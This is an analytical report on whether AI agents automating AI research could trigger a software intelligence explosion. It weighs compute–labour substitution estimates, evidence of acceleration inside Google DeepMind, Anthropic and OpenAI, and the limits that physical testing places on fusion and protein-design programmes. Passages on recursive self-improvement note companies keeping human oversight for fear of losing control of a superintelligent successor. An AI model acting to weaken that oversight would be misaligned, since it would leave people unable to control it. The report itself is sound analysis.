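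The answer strongly affects whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate of θ × A^φ × F^λ, where θ sets the overall speed and φ describes how far past advances make later ones easier or harder. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ be greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, F levels off no matter how many AI researchers are added, so φ alone would have to be greater than 1. But if φ were that high, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

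### How far to trust the estimates

The weakest data are the estimates of how much compute each company used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

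This assumption also affects the two estimates differently. If the ratio is fixed, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes in the data, so it cannot respond to their price. This alone pushes the second estimate towards zero, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

Even the ratio for 2024 is doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development that year went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may classify the same training runs differently, but a gap that large shows that outsiders know little about the ratio.

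The other data have problems too. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu took some wages from company accounts but estimated others from sources such as job advertisements, and they partly guessed which chips each company used. The years they list for each company add up to 25, not 27. They repeated the analysis in several ways to see whether the results held.

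| Version of the analysis | σ, raw compute | σ, full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to correct for hidden influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the first column is an exception. Its σ of 0.89 would make compute and labour complements and, with equal weights, would limit research effort to about 325 times its present level. Changing how they calculated one price moved the estimate across the line between complements and substitutes.

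Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve such predictions.

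### The case for a bottleneck

Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates appeared, Epoch AI had argued that compute would soon limit any acceleration driven by software alone. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. It cited a 2014 study in which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that with a σ this low, an acceleration would fade before software became even ten times as efficient.

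The ceiling of 5.7 in the worked example comes from this value of σ. A laboratory near that ceiling would also slow down over time if new ideas kept getting harder to find, because each advance would need more experiments than the last.

Factories are a poor guide to laboratories, but a second argument does not depend on them. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. A software intelligence explosion requires an r above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide margins of error.

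Those estimates assume that the whole research effort grows, but in an explosion driven by software, only labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute made up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. If σ is 1 and the companies spend their money efficiently, labour contributes only a third of the effect of research effort. Every estimate of r then falls to a third of its value, to between about 0.4 and 0.6. An explosion could therefore fail even without a hard ceiling.

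### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, describes as a rough note. One of his main arguments is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only because experiments use it. If better algorithms let a laboratory train an equally capable model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments at that level of capability on the same chips. The number of experiments would therefore grow along with the amount of research labour during a software intelligence explosion.

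A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Developers use more efficient algorithms to make their best models more capable, rather than to train the same model with less computation, so the number of experiments at that scale stays the same. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of experiments the world could run near that size therefore fell, yet progress in algorithms does not seem to have slowed.

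That is a serious objection to a σ of zero, but only if progress stayed steady. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence that it did is weak. The leading companies may also have kept running as many large experiments as before by taking a growing share of the world's chips.

Davidson also lists ways abundant thinking could get more out of each experiment. Agents could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as the software that lets a model use tools. In the formula, a shortage of either input holds back all progress. But if a laboratory can improve AI in several ways, it needs only one that does not depend heavily on compute.

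This argument is more persuasive for AI research than for most engineering. Davidson himself notes that a washing-machine factory has nothing comparable to running a smaller experiment. A programme that needs a new engine cannot always switch to an improvement that is easier to test.

Estimates from factories also count workers without accounting for their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. More able researchers choose better experiments, so adding ability may raise output even where adding people would not. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier finding that a better model often helps more than additional agents.

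Davidson's most direct objection is that the ceilings are implausibly low. Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which limits the speed-up to between about 2 and 100 times. Davidson finds it hard to believe that unlimited, extremely intelligent researchers would speed up AI progress less than tenfold. Davidson's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which allows a speed-up of at least 32 times. This objection relies on judgement instead of measurement, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling, as Davidson admits.

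Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that AI will improve its software enough to multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year without more hardware. At a ρ of −0.2, a shortage of compute would barely slow the early stages but could stop the later ones.

### Stretching the formula

The studies that Epoch AI relied on compare workplaces or years in which the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold. Over that range, very different values of σ give similar results. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 38% if σ is 0.71 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. Increasing labour 1,000-fold multiplies research effort by 4.9 at the lower value of σ and by 330 at the higher one.

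Davidson calls such extrapolation heroic and points out that economists use the formula mainly because it is mathematically convenient. Nobody has tested it over the range that matters here. The same objection applies to the optimistic estimate, so the 330-fold gain is no more reliable than the ceiling of 5.7.

The value of σ may also change over time. Factories cannot use a sudden influx of workers well until they reorganise, so economists tend to find higher values over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms invent new ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their laboratories in days or weeks. But they would have to find out which new methods work, which could itself require experiments.

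Another difficulty is that the formula is symmetric in its two inputs. If σ is 0.71, a laboratory with a fixed staff can't get more than 5.7 times its original research effort from extra compute either. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a million-fold in a decade, while staff numbers grew much less. If compute and labour really were such strong complements, the companies should have found long ago that extra compute was hardly worth buying, but they kept buying it. Defining K as the number of full-scale experiments avoids this problem, since that number grew slowly or not at all.

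The formula also puts no limit on the speed of progress when both inputs are plentiful. Ho and Whitfill observe that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Some discoveries also have to come before others. For a programme with a deadline, the length of its longest unavoidable test may matter more than σ.

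### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine a fully automated laboratory in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee, and each copy was as skilled as the original but thought 30 times as fast. This gave the laboratory 900 times as much cognitive labour, while the compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. The interviewees estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how much faster AI as a whole would progress.

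| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 2–2.5 for 10 years' worth, 3 for 30 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly much more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, 2.5–3.3 for 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5–10 for 10 |

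Forethought summarises these answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. With equal weights, the formula gives a ρ between about −1 and −0.07 for that range. This covers most of the range economists have found elsewhere and extends into Davidson's preferred range, so the interviews do little to settle the argument. But they suggest that experienced researchers expected a large loss, since even the highest estimate, 20 times, is far below 900.

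Most of the five researchers said the main obstacle was the time and compute that experiments need. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much experimental work would gain from better thinking. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the work by 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it would make the work ten times as fast. Their estimates for better experimental design ranged from about 10% faster to five times as fast.

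People disagreed partly because they had different experiments in mind. Small experiments often take longer to program than to run, so fast programmers would help a great deal. They would help less with large ones, because researchers have usually fixed the bugs at a smaller scale. Some methods also fail in small models but work in large ones. One interviewee cited training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which might not have improved OpenAI's GPT-2 but worked on GPT-3.

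The interviewers found all five through their own professional contacts, and think the group best represents researchers who expect fast progress. The five were also guessing about a situation none of them had experienced. The scenario was optimistic too, because the AI copies ran on extra chips and took none from the experiments.

### When thinkers and experiments share the same chips

In a real AI laboratory, each chip that runs an agent could be running an experiment instead. Suppose a laboratory uses all its chips for experiments and leaves the thinking to its staff. Suppose that switching every chip to agents would add 1,000 times the cognitive labour of the staff. This figure is cautious, given the earlier estimates of how many researcher-equivalents one developer's chips can supply.

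Moving a few chips from experiments to agents increases L greatly and reduces K only slightly, but moving too many leaves too few to test the agents' ideas. The table gives the best division of chips for each value of σ, assuming equal weights.

| σ | Share of chips running agents | Research effort | Effort if the agents had their own extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 12% | 3.6 | 4.9 |
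| 0.83 | 24% | 6.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 2.58 | Almost 100% | 320 | 330 |

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes a position close to the first row. It argues that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best human's, because they would use up chips without improving the choice of experiments. This makes sense if the laboratory already has more good ideas than it can test. But agents also write and debug the code for experiments, which could make the remaining chips more productive. In the example, running some agents benefits the laboratory at every value of σ above zero.

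How developers divide their chips should therefore reveal something about σ, but they publish little about it. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought the agents were worth the experiments it gave up. But without the starting share, the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would imply very different things about how well thinking replaces experiments. Economic models do not yet cover how compute is divided among its uses either, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves this to future research.

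The most direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, but that using AI labour would make it cheaper. They also suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Any engineering programme could ask its managers the same about engineers and tests. The answers might rule out a σ near zero, but few managers could tell a 38% gain from a 47% one. A useful trial would therefore have to give some teams 100 or 1,000 times as much labour as others, which a laboratory could now do with AI agents.

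## What has happened inside AI laboratories

The leading AI companies are large engineering programmes, and they have more compute and better models than an outside programme could buy. Most of their work happens on computers, where agents can do it. That makes them a favourable test case for whether computation can replace researchers. If computation has not made these companies much faster, it is unlikely to have done much for a programme that builds rockets.

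### Google DeepMind's two accounts

When Google DeepMind released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026, it assessed its own research in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The company found that AI had automated some parts of the work but that there was no significant "end-to-end acceleration", meaning that the whole process of getting from an idea to a better model was not clearly faster.

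iXBT gives the main figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% to 11.9%. The other 88% or so still needed a person to steer the agent or contribute. That is compatible with the 75%, because a person might correct a few lines of a change that an agent mostly wrote.

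AI's share of new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. If writing code had been the main obstacle to better models, an increase that large should have produced an obvious improvement in them.

Google DeepMind looked for an acceleration in an internal index of Gemini's scores on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, about 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance or a real acceleration that a few months of data are too noisy to confirm. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

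At the end of November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to design, train and debug its successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that he also credited it with the faster pace of development.

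The two accounts cover different periods. The report's figures on delegated code end in September, and Google released another Gemini 4 model, Neon, in November. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with only part of the improvement, traced much of it to investments and bets the company had made six or seven months earlier, and did not explain how the self-improvement works.

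AI can also help develop every new model without speeding up progress, if each model is harder to improve than the last. And improving one part of the work may have little effect on the whole. Xataka reports that in 2025 AlphaEvolve made a key component of Gemini run 23% faster. Google said at the time that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Both accounts come from a company with an interest in the answer. According to The Next Web, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has said that recursive self-improvement is becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI, and admitted that current revenue cannot justify the spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026. The company has the opposite incentive in a safety report, because finding a large acceleration would raise awkward questions about releasing the model. The report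 contains measurements, so it is the better evidence for the months up to September. Only a later reading of the same index could show whether things changed in the autumn.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Anthropic has published larger figures. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic warned that these numbers probably overstate the gain.

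In July METR (2026) worked out what eight times the code might mean for a researcher's total output. It used the same kind of production function that economists apply to labour and experiments, but with code (C) and everything else a researcher does (N) as the two inputs. If researchers spend about half their time on each, the simplest version is:

Output = C^0.5 × N^0.5

METR assumed, pessimistically, that AI helps only with code, so N stays the same. Multiplying C by 8 then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

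METR's figure is higher than what a researcher would gain by doing the same work with faster coding. By Amdahl's formula, making half of a job eight times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. METR's figure is higher because it also allows for researchers using the extra code for new things, such as a quick program to test an idea they would otherwise have argued about.

The simple version sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1, but METR found that the answer barely changes for any σ between 0.5 and 2. When code and other work are complements, researchers with faster tools spend less time coding. To produce eight times the code in fewer hours, they must code much more than eight times as fast, which offsets the lower value of each extra program. When the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so part of the eightfold rise comes from the extra hours. The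 table shows these calculations, along with the results if code output rose 100-fold instead.

| σ between code and other work | Time spent coding, at 8 times the code | Coding speed per hour, at 8 times the code | Researcher's speed-up at 8 times the code | Researcher's speed-up at 100 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 23 times | 2.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 1 | 50% | 8 times | 2.8 times | 10 times |
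| 2 | 83% | 4.8 times | 2.9 times | 26 times |

The agreement at eight times the code is close only by coincidence. At 100 times the code, the speed-up ranges from 3.8 to 26, and if σ is 0.5, no amount of code could raise it above 4. METR's result is therefore weak evidence of what much better coding agents would do.

The speed-up also depends on how much of a researcher's work is coding. The same formula would give a speed-up of 1.7 times if coding were a quarter of the work, and 4.8 times if it were three-quarters.

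The eightfold figure is itself a doubtful measure of useful code. Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different, so the time they would have needed to write the same code by hand overstates what they gained. METR (2026) tried to address this in a survey that asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. If the extra code at Anthropic were worth only four times the old amount, the researcher's speed-up would fall to 2.

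However, agents also help with reading, planning and analysing results, none of which METR counted. For the spring of 2026, a range of 1.5 to 4 times seems fair.

### From one researcher to the whole company

If all of a company's researchers worked 2.8 times as fast, its models would improve less than 2.8 times as fast, because experiments would still take the same time and use the same chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour makes up about a third of AI companies' research spending. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is 1, the speedup would multiply research effort by roughly 1.4, the cube root of 2.83.

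Speeding up existing researchers, unlike hiring more of them, should at least not add to the losses that λ measures.

Noam Brown's forecast is consistent with this arithmetic. Understanding AI reports that he does not rule out that large teams of agents could make AI research three times as fast, but he doubts that a hundredfold speed-up will come soon. With labour's share at a third, a threefold speed-up would take 27 times as much effective labour, and a hundredfold speed-up would take a million times as much, even if the agents never got in one another's way.

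### An outside look at Anthropic

METR has since measured Anthropic's progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

The main measure of the company's progress was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so this help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

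This is strong evidence against the idea that thinking is useless without more experiments, but there are good reasons to doubt the exact number. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this by saying that the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

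The acceleration is hard to see from outside the laboratories because the newest models in the data are unreleased. This may be part of why Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to differ. Google DeepMind's 1.3 is within the range of METR's analyses, and the same acceleration could fail a significance test with noisier data. But Anthropic may also have got more out of its agents.

The wording of such findings can depend on the threshold a company chooses. In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up by a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

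Employees' estimates of their own productivity gains were much higher. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

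The figures can still be roughly consistent. With labour's share at a third, progress 1.7 times as fast would require about five times the effective labour. That is more than METR's figure of 2.8 for the spring, as expected after several months of better models, and less than the 12 that employees reported. But some of any company's progress comes from training larger models, and that part had not sped up, so research must have sped up by more than 1.7 times. Either the agents increased effective labour more than fivefold, or a shortage of experiments held the company back less than the formula suggests. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and was not confident in its answer.

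### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports what the company's researchers said they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without agents. That is well below METR's 2.8, and far below 12. Researchers may have been reluctant to trade away their colleagues, and losing staff for three months does different damage from losing them permanently. But choosing between real alternatives may make people think harder than naming a multiple does.

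The median researcher's use of the agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at public prices. That would buy between 5 and 50 researcher-equivalents at the $48 to $480 a day calculated earlier, yet the typical researcher valued the agents at about two-thirds of a colleague. The comparison is rough because prices differ between models, but it suggests that counts based on tokens can overstate useful labour by a factor of ten or more.

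Part of the reason is that agents still fail often. Between March and October, their estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete all five without help only 2% of the time. A person who can correct mistakes between tasks is therefore very valuable, even if agents do most of the work.

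### The work people have kept

At Google DeepMind, people still choose the research directions, design the experiments, find out why training has gone wrong and check every code change before release. Anthropic's agents recovered almost the whole performance gap in the alignment experiment described earlier, but people had set the problem. METR found that AI sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and saw only some signs that fully independent contributions would soon matter more.

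Toby Ord objects that many forecasts treat AI research as just programming. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new kinds of model, and Ord argued in July 2026 that AI systems had not shown they could do these things. If that is right, better coding agents will bring less and less benefit as coding takes up less of the work. Since then, OpenAI's results on fluid flow and other mathematical proofs have made it harder to say that models lack original ideas. But in most of those cases, people had already chosen a precisely stated problem, which a research director rarely has.

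People still do some of this work because AI cannot do it well enough. Argon solved only about half of the tasks in one of Google DeepMind's internal tests, and OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that agents attempted. According to McCandlish, METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

Companies have chosen to keep other work for people. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would never completely give up human oversight, for fear of losing control of a superintelligent system. OpenAI wrote that nobody should read its reporting as an intention to pursue full self-improvement. A company might also want a person to approve each large training run even if an agent chose as well as a senior researcher nine times out of ten, since an hour of that person's time costs almost nothing compared with weeks of wasted chip time. Ord mentions that a researcher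 who hands over a four-hour task also misses the understanding that doing it would have brought.

The choice of how to divide compute between teams is the hardest to classify because companies publish so little about it. Vihan Jain, who leads work on self-improvement at Google DeepMind, has written that a new stage begins when the team refining a model asks for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips. In that case, people still decide what each team gets, but they are allocating agents instead of chips.

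Google DeepMind's 88% figure does not distinguish between staff contributing to a change because the agent would fail and staff contributing because of rules or habit. A company could separate these causes with a trial in which its researchers and its agents each rank the same list of proposed experiments. It would then run a random sample from the list and see whose ranking was better. The trial would use chips on some experiments that neither group wanted, but it would take far fewer resources than handing over a research programme to find out.

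People inside the companies seem to think AI's remaining limitations are temporary. In an October report from Gladstone AI, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments intervened. IFP, an American think tank, is more cautious. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but thinks the resulting acceleration is much less well understood.

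An AI company's reason for keeping a decision from its agents matters to other programmes. If the company fears losing control of a successor model, a programme designing a bridge or a battery could reasonably let agents make the equivalent decision. If the reason is that the agents would choose badly, the programme still needs someone who can choose well.

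## Building and testing in the physical world

AI companies do most of their work on computers, but a programme to build a machine also involves welding steel, pouring concrete and waiting for test results. Even if thinking were free and instant, most of these steps would remain. The time saved would depend on how long the steps take and which of them have to wait for a design.

### A ten-year programme

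Suppose a new kind of power plant takes three years to design, four to build and three to test, and each stage must finish before the next can start. If agents make design 100 times as fast, it takes 11 days instead of three years, and the whole programme shortens from ten years to about seven.

Amdahl's law also applies here. If one part of a job takes a share p of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times as fast. In this case the faster part is design, with p = 0.3 and k = 100, so the programme goes 1.42 times as fast. Instantaneous design would raise that only to 1.43, because speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took.

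| Change | Design (years) | Construction (years) | Testing (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Design 10 times as fast | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 7.3 |
| Design 100 times as fast | 0.03 | 4 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Design 100 times as fast, half the testing | 0.03 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Design 100 times as fast, half the testing, a quarter off construction | 0.03 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

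Speeding up design 100 times instead of 10 times saves only about three more months. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.6, the extra speed would require about 2,150 agents instead of 46 and make the design cost 4.6 times as much. Halving the testing time saves 18 months, so the programme should assign most of those agents to shortening the tests.

The example assumes that nothing else happens during the design stage. Suppose crews spend two years preparing the site while engineers work on the design. At present the site work does not affect the finishing date, because the design takes longer. But if the design takes 11 days, construction still has to wait two years for the site, and the programme takes nine years instead of seven.

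The example can also understate the savings, because engineers keep designing after the tests begin. The three years of testing might consist of six rounds, each with three months of tests and three months of redesign. Agents that made the redesign almost instant would then halve the testing stage without removing any tests.

### What thinking can shorten

Agents can shorten physical work by making some of it unnecessary. A good simulation can reveal a fault before anyone builds the part, as the implosion calculations did at Los Alamos. If each prototype takes six months, building three instead of six saves 18 months.

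Better schedules save time too. A planner who sees that a large forging will take two years to arrive can order it before the rest of the design is finished. Agents could recalculate such a plan whenever a delivery was delayed, which few human planners have time to do.

Ageing is much harder to speed up. The inner wall of a fusion plant has to withstand years of bombardment by the neutrons that fusion releases. Engineers can expose samples to stronger radiation or higher temperatures, but they then have to assume that fast damage resembles slow damage. A better theory might justify a shorter test, but engineers would still want to check it against samples aged at the normal rate, which take years to produce.

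Computation can speed up construction only in part. Good plans reduce the hours that crews spend waiting for parts or redoing mistakes, but somebody still has to make each weld. Agents could also do some of the licensing work, such as drafting the application and answering a regulator's questions overnight. However, the regulator's staff have to be satisfied that the answers are right, and the law may require public hearings or fixed periods for comment. Shortening those periods would take government action, however much computation a programme has.

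### A fusion machine in assembly

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped device that uses magnets to confine gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The company wants SPARC to produce more energy than it consumes, and then plans to build a power plant called ARC.

Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure* gives Commonwealth Fusion Systems' schedule as of January 2026. The company had installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets, each weighing 24 tonnes, and expected to install the rest by the end of the summer. It aimed to reach net energy in 2027 and to connect ARC to the grid in the early 2030s. At the end of July, chief executive Bob Mumgaard said SPARC was about 80% complete but gave no new completion date, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems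 Raises Another $1 Billion*. By then investors had put $4 billion into the company.

The company is also building a digital twin of SPARC with Nvidia and Siemens. This detailed simulation will run alongside the machine and compare its measurements with predictions. Mumgaard expects it to compress years of manual experiments into a few weeks, but the twin needs data from a working machine, so the company has to finish SPARC before it can get the full benefit. Agents became good enough to help in 2026, after engineers had done most of SPARC's design, and much of the remaining work was assembly.

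Agents may help more with ARC, a plant the company is developing in parallel with SPARC, before SPARC has shown that the approach works. This takes some of ARC's design off the critical path, but the engineers may have to redo it if SPARC behaves unexpectedly. Agents make that risk more acceptable because they could revise the drawings quickly, although they could not do the same for concrete that crews had already poured.

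### One protein in nine

Protein design is a good field for measuring what physical tests add, because each test takes weeks instead of years. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. One use for such proteins is blocking a signal that helps cancer cells evade the immune system.

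In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed shapes for minibinders, small proteins meant to attach to the targets. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN then proposed an amino acid sequence for each shape, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

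Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) also gives the results of the other laboratory tests.

| What the model designed | Candidates tested | Candidates that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New minibinder shapes for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| Sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 14 | 13% |
| New sequences for known minibinders | 189 | 109 | 58% |
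| New gripping loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Changes to fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The last three success rates are much higher because the model started from proteins that already worked. Earlier laboratory research had provided most of the information needed, and the model's changes only had to preserve the proteins' function.

For the new shapes, software selected 322 candidates, and laboratory tests identified the 35 that bound. The software could not have picked out those 35 alone, because all 322 had already passed its selection. Success varied greatly by target, with 18 of the 35 binding to a protein called IL-17A and only one to another called TrkA. A team without a laboratory would not have known which targets it was doing well on.

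Whether a protein binds to its target is also only the first thing a drug developer needs to know. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI* that a protein can bind without changing what the target does. OpenAI itself says researchers would still have to find out how selectively the proteins bind, how stable they are and what biological effects they have. Answering each of those questions requires more laboratory work, and some require tests in animals or patients.

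The 11% binding rate does not show that GPT-6.2 is better than older tools. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, although the rates depend on how strictly each team filters its candidates and what it counts as binding. According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI's best reply is that, for one new shape, its model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

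A smaller test gave a similar rate. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes an agent that designed up to 1,000 proteins to bind GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease. A laboratory tested 89 of the designs and found six strong binders, or 6.7%. An earlier attempt at the same target had tested 30 designs and found none. Even if each design had a 6.7% chance of success, a test of 30 would find none about 12% of the time, so luck may explain part of the difference.

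### What agents learn from a failed round

Laboratory tests can sort good candidates from bad ones, and agents can also use the failures to improve the next batch. Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, tested this with aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold into shapes that can bind to a protein. Agents at Google designed about 1,000 candidates in each of three rounds and saw the laboratory results before starting the next.

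| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin, a blood-clotting protein | 0% | 26% | 42% |
| Myoglobin, a muscle protein | 10% | 4% | 34% |

The table gives the share of newly designed candidates that bound. All the first thrombin designs failed because the working part of each strand stuck to the standard ends that the laboratory adds for copying DNA. The agents fixed this in the second round by clamping the strands into shape.

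For myoglobin, the agents used their first results to make many more strands of a promising type called a G-quadruplex. Most of the binders in the second round also stuck to other proteins, and the share specific to myoglobin fell from 75% to 19%. An agent worked out the cause from the raw data without human help. The agents then moved most of the third batch to other shapes, and the share recovered to 72%.

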